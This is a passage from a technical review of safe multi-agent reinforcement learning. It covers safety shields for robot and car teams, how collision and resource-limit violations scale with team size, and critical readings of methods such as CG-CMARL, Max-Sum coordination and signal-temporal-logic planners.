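Local shields can also be built without a central one, if each agent can rely on certain behaviour from its teammates. Brorholt and colleagues use a platoon of ten cars, nine of them controlled by agents. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The gap must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

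A car cannot guarantee a safe gap to the car in front on its own, because if the car behind hits it, both stop, and the gap ahead may grow or shrink out of its control. It can keep a safe gap if the car behind is guaranteed not to hit it. The rearmost car needs no such guarantee, the next car relies on the rearmost car's guarantee, and so on up the platoon. This is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, and the fixed order prevents two agents from each relying on the other's guarantee to justify its own.

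The approach makes synthesis much faster. For a platoon with two agents, synthesis of a central shield was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When the maximum gap was cut to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and local shields took 3 seconds. With the full range, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could reuse it. Shields for a chemical plant with ten agents took less than a second.

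Brorholt and colleagues observed no violations in the platoon. They trained its agents one after another, and the team reached an average cost of 26,435. The best unshielded MAPPO team had a cost of only 16,854, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. Many other MAPPO runs had costs above 100,000, mainly because of penalties for crashes. In the chemical plant, the best cost was 172 for the shielded agents and 291 for MAPPO.

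The designer has to write the promises and put them in order, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". Robots that meet head-on at a crossing have no natural order, unlike cars in a line.

### Local shields when agents see different things

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (April 2026) covers agents that share no observations. The designer describes the possible transitions, observations and starting states, and specifies which states are allowed to follow which. Each agent's shield tracks every situation consistent with what the agent has seen, and permits an action only if it would permit that action in all of those situations.

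Memory can make up for some missing information. In one example, two agents see nothing but still reach their targets without colliding, because their shields step through a fixed sequence of moves.

The experiments used two or three agents on grids of up to 5 × 5 cells. The table gives percentages of runs for a cautious shield and a more permissive one on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. In these runs, agents chose randomly among their permitted actions.

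| Agents | View radius | Cautious: all reached targets | Permissive: all reached targets | Permissive: no safe action found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5.1 | 92.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 90.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.6 | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 53.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 25.6 | 41.4 |

Without a shield, 72.7% of runs with two agents and 96.9% of runs with three ended in a collision. With either shield, none did. But the cautious shield prevented collisions largely by keeping agents in place, and with three agents and a short view the permissive shield often had no action to recommend. A real robot has to do something at that point, even if it only stops, and the shield can't guarantee that stopping is safe.

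### Contracts that recover coordinated actions

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) aims to recover good joint actions that separate masks exclude. In its opening example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only (1, 1) is unsafe, and (1, 0) is the best joint action. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever its teammate does, both must choose 0. But if agent 2 commits to always choosing 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1.

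A *contract* gives each agent an LTL obligation of this kind. The synthesis program certifies a contract if the obligations together imply the team's rule and the agents can always meet them with masks that form a product set. It checks all the obligations at once, so the dependencies between agents can be circular, which Brorholt and colleagues' fixed order does not allow. During training, a selection algorithm tries the certified contracts and favours those with higher team reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so each episode stays safe.

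The paper proves that the team can still reach the best safe return if some certified contract permits an optimal deterministic policy. But each contract gives a product set, so in the example no single contract can permit both (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the same state.

The paper's example also makes the older algorithm from Melcer and colleagues (2022) look weaker than it is. That algorithm does not require an action to be safe against everything a teammate could do. If it starts from (1, 0), it also keeps (0, 0), and the best joint action remains allowed. Contracts have the advantage that the team chooses among them by reward instead of relying on an arbitrary starting point.

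The experiments covered six tasks with two or three agents. The paper reports that contracts improved reward wherever ordinary local shields were available, and that the results approached those of a shielded central learner. It shows these results as curves from three training runs per setting but does not quantify the reward lost. There were sometimes few contracts to choose from. In one task, the search considered two and certified only one.

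This is also the only one of these studies that shields VDN. Its ordinary masks had to be safe against every teammate action. No such masks existed in two tasks, one of them a warehouse queue, so it left shielded VDN out of both. Contract masks are product sets, so VDN could use them too, but the paper combined them only with independent learners.

### How far the guarantee reaches

A shield enforces the rule as written. In the April 2026 experiments, a collision counts only when two agents end a step in the same cell, so two robots that swap cells do not break the rule, even though real robots would crash. Melcer and colleagues' 2022 rule also forbids swaps. A safety rule doesn't require progress either, so robots that never move can satisfy it.

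A shield also needs an accurate model of the environment. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their environment models with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones. A proof of safety would not have revealed these errors, because it assumes the model is correct. When Xiao and colleagues replaced known dynamics with a learned model, their safety rates stayed above 90% with four and eight agents but were no longer perfect. That may be an improvement on penalties, but it is far from the guarantee a shield is supposed to provide.

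The computation needed to build a shield limits the size of the team. Two robots in a row of six cells have 36 combinations of positions, and ten robots have about 60 million. Melcer and colleagues' central shield for two agents in a grid had 71,130 states before they removed duplicates and unreachable states, and the version with momentum had 170,348. Their splitting algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the central shield, so it is fast only if that shield is small enough to build. Synthesising local shields directly may be undecidable in some cases.

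This growth also affects contracts, because certifying one means searching every combination of environment state and each agent's progress through its obligation. Compositional shields avoid it when each agent's safety depends on only a few neighbours, as in the platoon. The next section covers signal temporal logic, a variant of temporal logic for continuous quantities and deadlines, which other work uses to plan for larger teams.

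## What happens to constraint violations as the team grows

Learned policies can run in teams far too large for a central shield, but they aren't guaranteed to stay within their limits as agents are added. Part of the effect of adding agents is independent of learning, because a larger team makes some limits harder to meet and others easier even if each agent behaves just as safely.

### Limits that get harder and limits that get easier

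Suppose each warehouse robot strays out of its permitted area in 1 of every 1,000 time steps, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of $N$ robots does so in a given step is $1 - 0.999^N$, which is about 1% for ten robots and 63% for 1,000.

A team of $N$ robots has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs that could collide. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and 100 robots form 4,950. If each pair collides in 1 of every 1,000 steps, independently of the other pairs, a team of 100 has a collision in almost every step.

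Suppose that each robot is charging with probability 0.4 and that at most half of the team may charge at once. The share of robots charging varies less in a larger team. Its standard deviation is about 15 percentage points with ten robots and 5 with 100, so the larger team exceeds the limit much less often.

| Probability per step | 10 robots | 100 robots | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one robot leaves its area | 1% | 10% | 63% |
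| At least one pair collides | 4% | 99% | almost 100% |
| More than half the robots charge | 17% | 2% | almost 0% |

The last row improves only because the limit grows with the team. If the circuit still serves only five robots when the team grows from 10 to 20, the probability of overload rises from 17% to 87%.

The second row assumes that a pair's chance of colliding stays the same however many robots there are. That is reasonable if robots are added to the same floor. If the floor area grows in proportion to the team, each robot has about as many neighbours as before, and collisions grow roughly in proportion to $N$.

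The violation rate also depends on whether the robots act independently. If all the robots run low on battery together and make the same choice, then 40% of the time more than half of them charge, whatever the team size. Acting together has the opposite effect on the limit on areas. If all the robots stray in the same steps, a violation occurs in only 0.1% of steps, even with 1,000 robots.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* limits how often devices may offload tasks to a shared resource. Each device decides whether to offload a task or process it itself, subject to shared constraints that change only occasionally. The paper reports better performance than centralised and independent baselines, especially in large systems. Such limits should protect a shared server best when there are many devices and they don't all become busy at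 once.

The definition of safety also affects how a large team scores. In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues aim for zero violations, rather than the usual goal of keeping the mean violation below a threshold. Even a weaker target, such as a 1% probability of any collision per step, is demanding for a large team. With 100 robots, it allows each pair to collide in only about 1 step in 500,000.

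### Why each agent may also become less careful

So far we have assumed that each agent's violation rate stays fixed as the team grows, but training can raise it. *Locality Matters* (Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz, 2021) argues that value decomposition from one global reward learns more slowly and performs worse in large environments because credit assignment gets harder. A shared cost for collisions has the same credit assignment problem.

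Their method, LOMAQ, divides the agents into groups that don't overlap. Each group $J$ has its own reward and its own mixer $F_J$:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_J F_J(Q_1, \dots, Q_N)$$

Every mixer is monotonic in all the utilities, so the sum of the mixers' outputs is too, and the agents can still choose their actions separately. With a single group, the condition is the same as QMIX's. Smaller groups give more precise feedback but reduce the range of tasks that the mixers can represent. Suppose robot 1 loses 1 point by giving way and robot 2 gains 3. Giving way is better for the team, so it must have the higher utility for robot 1. But if robot 1 is a group of its own, a monotonic mixer can't give that higher utility the lower group value it needs.

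Zohar and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost during learning in a simplified one-step problem. The bound depends on the number of joint actions within each group, summed over the groups. With ten agents, five actions each and every agent in its own group, the sum is 50, compared with almost ten million joint actions for a central learner. VDN and QMIX already avoid searching all those joint actions, so the bound doesn't show how far LOMAQ improves on them.

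LOMAQ has no constraints, and its basic version assumes that each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, which rules out collision costs. Larger groups could cover collisions between their members, but dividing the team into separate groups would still miss collisions between agents in different groups. A coordination graph can cover those pairs because its groups can overlap.

### How CG-CMARL learns from pairs

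In CG-CMARL, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use a coordination graph with a term for every pair of agents. For agents $i$ and $k$, let $r_{ik}$ be the pair's reward and let the cost $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the two are too close and 0 otherwise. The targets for the pair's reward value and cost value are

$$y^r = r_{ik} + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{b}} Q^r(s_{ik}', \mathbf{b}), \qquad y^c = c_{ik} + \gamma\, Q^c(s_{ik}', \mathbf{b}^*)$$

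Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a joint action of the two agents, and $\mathbf{b}^*$ is the one with the highest reward value. The agents act to maximise

$$\sum_{i<k} \big( Q^r(s_{ik}, a_i, a_k) - \lambda\, Q^c(s_{ik}, a_i, a_k) \big)$$

Neither target contains the multiplier $\lambda$, so a designer can change $\lambda$ after training and get a different balance of reward and safety from the same network.

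All pairs share one network with two sets of outputs, and experience from any pair trains it, so a larger team does not need more networks. The network's input does grow with the team. In the experiments it includes the position of every landmark, and there is one landmark per agent, so a network trained with three agents has the wrong input size for a team of ten.

The pair's reward is $r_{ik} = D_i + D_k$, where $D_i$ is how much the team's landmark coverage score would fall without agent $i$. An agent belongs to $N-1$ pairs, so the sum over pairs counts its contribution $N-1$ times (twice with three agents, nine times with ten), but it counts each collision only once. The same multiplier therefore penalizes collisions less, relative to coverage, in a larger team.

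During training, each agent adjusts its own multiplier after every episode, and the team uses the average. The experiments set the collision limit to zero, and the cost can't be negative, so the multipliers never fall and can rise only to a cap. For testing, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues instead set the multiplier by hand to values between 0 and 10. The results show which trade-offs are available, but not whether the automatic adjustment would find a policy that meets a given limit.

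### Choosing actions with Max-Sum

Ten agents with 25 actions each have about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ joint actions, so they can't search them all. *Max-Sum* lets them look for the best one by exchanging messages. Write $Q_{ik}$ for the pair's combined value. For each action $a_i$, agent $k$'s message to agent $i$ gives the best value available through agent $k$:

$$M_{k \to i}(a_i) = \max_{a_k} \Big[ Q_{ik}(a_i, a_k) + \sum_{j \ne i,k} M_{j \to k}(a_k) \Big]$$

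The sum contains the messages agent $k$ has received from its other partners. It excludes agent $i$'s own message, which would otherwise return to agent $i$ and be counted twice. After several rounds, each agent adds up its incoming messages for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose three robots stand in a row, and only neighbours can get in each other's way. These illustrative tables give the two pairs' values.

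| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes** | −10 | 4 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | 5 | 0 |

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 3 goes** | −10 | 6 |
| **Robot 3 waits** | 1 | 0 |

Robot 1's message to robot 2 is 5 for going and 4 for waiting, so robot 2 would go if it considered only robot 1. Robot 3's message is 1 for going and 6 for waiting. The totals are 6 for going and 10 for waiting, so robot 2 waits. Its messages then lead robots 1 and 3 to go, and the team gets 4 + 6 = 10, the highest value possible.

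Max-Sum is exact here because the links form no loop. But in CG-CMARL every agent is linked to every other, so any three agents form a loop, and the same information can travel around it and be counted more than once. To steady the process, CG-CMARL runs ten rounds and mixes 70% of each new message with 30% of the old one. The resulting joint action is not guaranteed to be the best.

Ties cause a different problem, even for two agents. In the earlier door game, each robot receives the same message for either door, so the robots can collide if they break the tie at random. A slight preference for one of the two safe assignments would fix this. Exact ties are also unlikely with learned values and continuous positions.

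The computation grows with the number of agent pairs, so ten rounds take about 280,000 operations per time step with ten agents and would take about 31 million with 100. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues call execution fully decentralised because no agent needs the global state. Unlike VDN and QMIX agents, however, these agents need both agents' positions and velocities to compute each pair's value, and they must exchange messages before every action.

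### What the error bound and the proof leave open

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues bound the difference between the learned team value $\hat{Q}$ and the optimal one $Q^*$:

$$\|\hat{Q} - Q^*\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\epsilon_{MS}}{1-\gamma} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \epsilon_{NN}$$

The left side is the largest error over all states and joint actions. On the right, $\epsilon_{MS}$ is the error from Max-Sum, $n$ is the amount of data and $\epsilon_{NN}$ is the neural network's error. The *structural error* $\beta$ arises because each pair learns as if its two agents had no other partners.

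This error can grow quickly with the team. Suppose each pair earns 1 if its two agents use different doors, and there are only two doors. Each pair's estimate is 1, so the estimates sum to 3 for three agents and 45 for ten. The most these teams can earn is 2 and 25, so the overestimate rises from 1 to 20. The structural error is zero if no agent belongs to more than one pair, but when every pair has its own term, this is true only for a team of two. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues expect the error to be small in their task, where collision penalties are weak compared with landmark rewards, but they did not measure it.

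The bound is also loose, so it is more useful for identifying sources of error than for predicting performance. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a structural error of 0.01 allows an error of 1 in the team value. By the paper's follow-up result, the return could then be as much as 200 below the optimum.

Their proof that the multiplier leads to an optimal policy has larger gaps. It assumes strong duality when agents choose independently, but the earlier matching game showed that this can fail. It also requires Slater's condition, that some policy stays strictly below the limit. The experiments set the limit at zero collisions, and no policy can have fewer, so the condition fails there. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence guarantees don't strictly apply to the policy the agents execute, because the cost value describes agents that ignore the constraint after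 the current step.

### Tests with three to ten agents

The test task was Simple Spread, the landmark-covering task from the PairVDN experiments. *Coverage* is the share of landmarks with an agent nearby at the end of an episode. The collision figure is the average number of overlapping pairs per time step. Each setting had two training runs. The table gives the results for a multiplier of 1.

| Agents | Pairs | Collisions per step | Collisions per pair per step | Coverage |
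|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.0034 | 0.0011 | 17.5% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0103 | 0.0017 | 26.8% |
| 6 | 15 | 0.0289 | 0.0019 | 28.7% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0534 | 0.0012 | 21.8% |

When a team grows from three agents to ten, collisions rise almost 16-fold and the number of pairs rises 15-fold, so the rate per pair barely changes. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues call the increase in the total almost entirely a "combinatorial artifact". Anyone running the team still has to deal with more collisions, since the average rises from one overlapping pair every 294 steps to one every 19.

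The steady rate per pair is also hard to interpret, because the task changes with team size. Agents have a radius of 0.08 in teams of three and four, 0.065 in teams of six and 0.051 in teams of ten. The area in which two agents overlap is therefore 60% smaller in the largest team. Adjusting for area alone would raise the ten-agent rate to about 0.003, more than two and a half times the three-agent rate. (This is a rough correction, since the agents don't move at random.)

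The safety margin also changes with team size. During training, two agents count as colliding when they are less than 0.2 apart, regardless of how large the agents are. In testing, they count as colliding only when they overlap, which happens below a distance of 0.16 in the small teams and about 0.10 in the team of ten. The largest team therefore learns to keep a much wider margin than its test requires.

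The penalty is effectively weaker in larger teams, which has the opposite effect. Raising the multiplier from 0 to 1 cuts coverage from 47.6% to 17.5% with three agents, but only from 27.1% to 21.8% with ten. Comparing team sizes at the same multiplier therefore means comparing teams that are not equally cautious.

A more direct test is to fix a limit and find the highest coverage within it, using all the multipliers in the paper's appendix. The two limits below are examples.

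| Highest coverage with at most | 3 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 collisions per step in the whole team | 47.6% | 38.9% | 22.4% | 1.9% |
| 0.002 collisions per step for each pair | 47.6% | 26.8% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

The team of ten can still do about half as well as the team of three if the limit applies to each pair on average, but if the limit applies to the whole team, the team of ten can meet it only by covering almost nothing.

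### QMIX and the other baselines

The same experiments include QMIX at all four team sizes. The table compares methods without any penalty for collisions. Each cell gives coverage in percent, followed by collisions per step.

| | 3 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 7.8 / 0.005 | 3.7 / 0.018 | 1.9 / 0.022 | 0.9 / 0.037 |
| Independent Q-learning | 20.6 / 0.052 | 17.2 / 0.084 | 15.8 / 0.106 | 16.7 / 0.209 |
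| CG-CMARL, multiplier 0 | 47.6 / 0.006 | 37.5 / 0.024 | 33.3 / 0.041 | 27.1 / 0.122 |

QMIX's low collision figures partly reflect inactivity, because its agents cover almost no landmarks. Independent learners cover far more at every team size, which suggests that QMIX was poorly set up for this task. Tuning made a large difference to QMIX on StarCraft and may do so here.

Adding a collision penalty to QMIX's reward did not help. With three, four and six agents, collisions were slightly higher under the largest penalty weight than without a penalty. With ten agents, they fell from 0.037 to 0.022, but coverage fell to zero.

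CG-CMARL does much better than DCG, an earlier coordination-graph method, even with a multiplier of 0, which makes it ignore collisions when choosing actions. With three agents and no penalty, DCG covers 21.6% of landmarks and has eight times as many collisions as CG-CMARL. This suggests that constraint handling isn't the main source of CG-CMARL's lead over the value-based baselines. The rewards it tailors to each pair of agents may explain much of the difference.

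Amaya-Corredor and colleagues state that CG-CMARL dominates every baseline, meaning that for each one, some multiplier gives at least as much coverage with no more collisions. Their results with ten agents contradict this. MAPPO with a penalty reaches 17.4% coverage with 0.039 collisions per step, and no CG-CMARL setting matches both figures. MAPPO-Lagrangian averages 12.6% coverage with 0.025 collisions per step, which beats CG-CMARL with a multiplier of 2 on both measures. However, that average is unreliable because the reported spread implies that one of the two runs covered about 21% of landmarks and the other about 4%.

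The paper's main text also gives coverage of 70–82% for three agents, but the highest figure in its appendix is 47.6%. The appendix figures match the plotted results, so they are probably more reliable.

### Ignoring agents that are far away

CG-CMARL's all-pairs graph requires a lot of computation in large teams, and many of those pairs may never meet. *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead has each agent learn only from its neighbours. Its method, Scal-MAPPO-L, keeps the sequential policy updates of MAPPO-Lagrangian but estimates each agent's advantage using only agents within $\kappa$ links of it in the network.

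This relies on *spatial correlation decay*, the assumption that agents affect one another less the further apart they are. Suppose robots stand in a long line and each extra link halves one robot's influence on another. Robots more than three links away then account for at most an eighth of the total influence on any robot, however long the line is. Zhang and colleagues bound the information lost by leaving out distant agents, and include that bound in each policy update so that the reward can still improve without violating the constraints.

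The assumption is plausible for collisions but not for every team constraint. If all the robots charge from one 12 kW circuit, a robot at the far end of the building uses as much capacity as one nearby. Its influence doesn't decay with distance, so a method that ignores distant robots can't calculate how much capacity is left.

On three tasks with simulated robots, the method came close to MAPPO-Lagrangian, and sometimes beat it, once $\kappa$ was at least 3. One of these tasks divides the joints of a four-legged robot among four agents. In any connected network of four agents, every agent is within three links of the others, so $\kappa = 3$ includes the whole team. The result shows that the method works with enough information, but this task doesn't test whether ignoring distant agents is safe in a large team.

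### Signal temporal logic with up to 32 agents

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) can express rules such as "reach the wash station within 60 seconds and always stay at least 0.5 metres from the racks". It gives each path a *robustness* score, which is positive if the path satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. If reaching the station means coming within 1 metre of it, a robot that gets within 0.4 metres in time scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on the first part. If the robot never comes closer than 0.7 metres to a rack, it scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 on the second. Because "and" requires both parts to hold, the path's score is the lower of the two, 0.2. A neural network can learn to raise this score by gradient descent.

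Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Safe Multi-Agent Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, used this score to train planners for teams of up to 32. Their method is not value decomposition, and it needs a model of how the agents move. It has two parts:

- A planner gives each agent a sequence of goals. It uses a *graph neural network*, in which each agent combines information from those nearby, with the same weights for every agent. The same planner can therefore run in teams of different sizes. Training rewards plans that have high robustness and that the agents can actually follow.
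- A controller steers each agent towards its goals and away from the others. It learns a *control barrier function* $h$, which is non-negative in safe states. The closer $h$ is to zero, the more slowly the controller may let it fall, so it should never become negative.

The barrier guarantees safety only if this condition holds in every safe state. A learned function may violate it in some states, and the agents sometimes collided.

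The alternative is to compute the plans with mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method. Avoiding collisions within the plan requires extra variables for every pair of agents. With two places to visit, planning took 292 seconds for three agents and had not finished after 50 minutes for five. For the larger comparison, Eappen and colleagues therefore used an exact planner that plans for each agent separately, and left collision avoidance to the same learned controller. The table gives the percentage of agents that avoided collisions in tests with simulated cars.

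| Task | Learned planner, 8 agents | 16 agents | 32 agents | Exact planner, 32 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the goals in one of two rooms | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 20.0 |
| Visit all locations in any order | 100 | 96.3 | 85.0 | 56.9 |
| Patrol the same locations repeatedly | 100 | 97.5 | 86.3 | 38.8 |
| Visit locations in a fixed order | 95.0 | 93.8 | 76.3 | 64.4 |

Eappen and colleagues describe these as percentages of runs. But they report 30 runs per experiment, and 76.25% of 30 is not a whole number, so the figures appear to count individual agents. If so, the average number of agents that collided per run in the fixed-order task rose from 0.4 in teams of eight to 7.6 in teams of 32. This 19-fold increase is close to the 18-fold increase in the number of pairs of agents. At least 24% of runs with 32 agents included a collision, and the true share is probably much higher.

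Teams with fewer collisions were again not always better at the task. When Eappen and colleagues removed the graph network from the planner in the 32-agent fixed-order task, the share of agents that avoided collisions rose from 76.3% to 96.3%, but the share that completed the task fell from 89% to 47%.

The team rules are also limited, since every agent follows its own copy of the same specification and the only joint requirement is to avoid collisions. A rule such as "no robot enters the aisle until the robot inside has left" depends on several agents' progress, and Eappen and colleagues note that their approach doesn't extend easily to specifications that need this kind of global coordination.

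### The missing test for constrained VDN and QMIX

None of the constrained versions of VDN and QMIX in the earlier sections comes with a test that varies only the team size and reports violations at each size. CMIX met its delay limits with 30 to 60 vehicles, so a constrained version of QMIX can work in a fairly large team, but that task did not involve collisions. The CG-CMARL experiments tested penalised QMIX at four team sizes on tasks where agents could collide, but the teams performed too poorly at every size to show how a competent team would scale.

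A useful test would start with a tuned QMIX team that can do the task without constraints. It would then add agents, once on a floor of fixed size and once on a floor that grows with the team, without changing the agents' size or the definition of a collision. It would need to report violations for the whole team as well as per agent or pair. It would also need to report the reward, because a team can avoid collisions by standing still.
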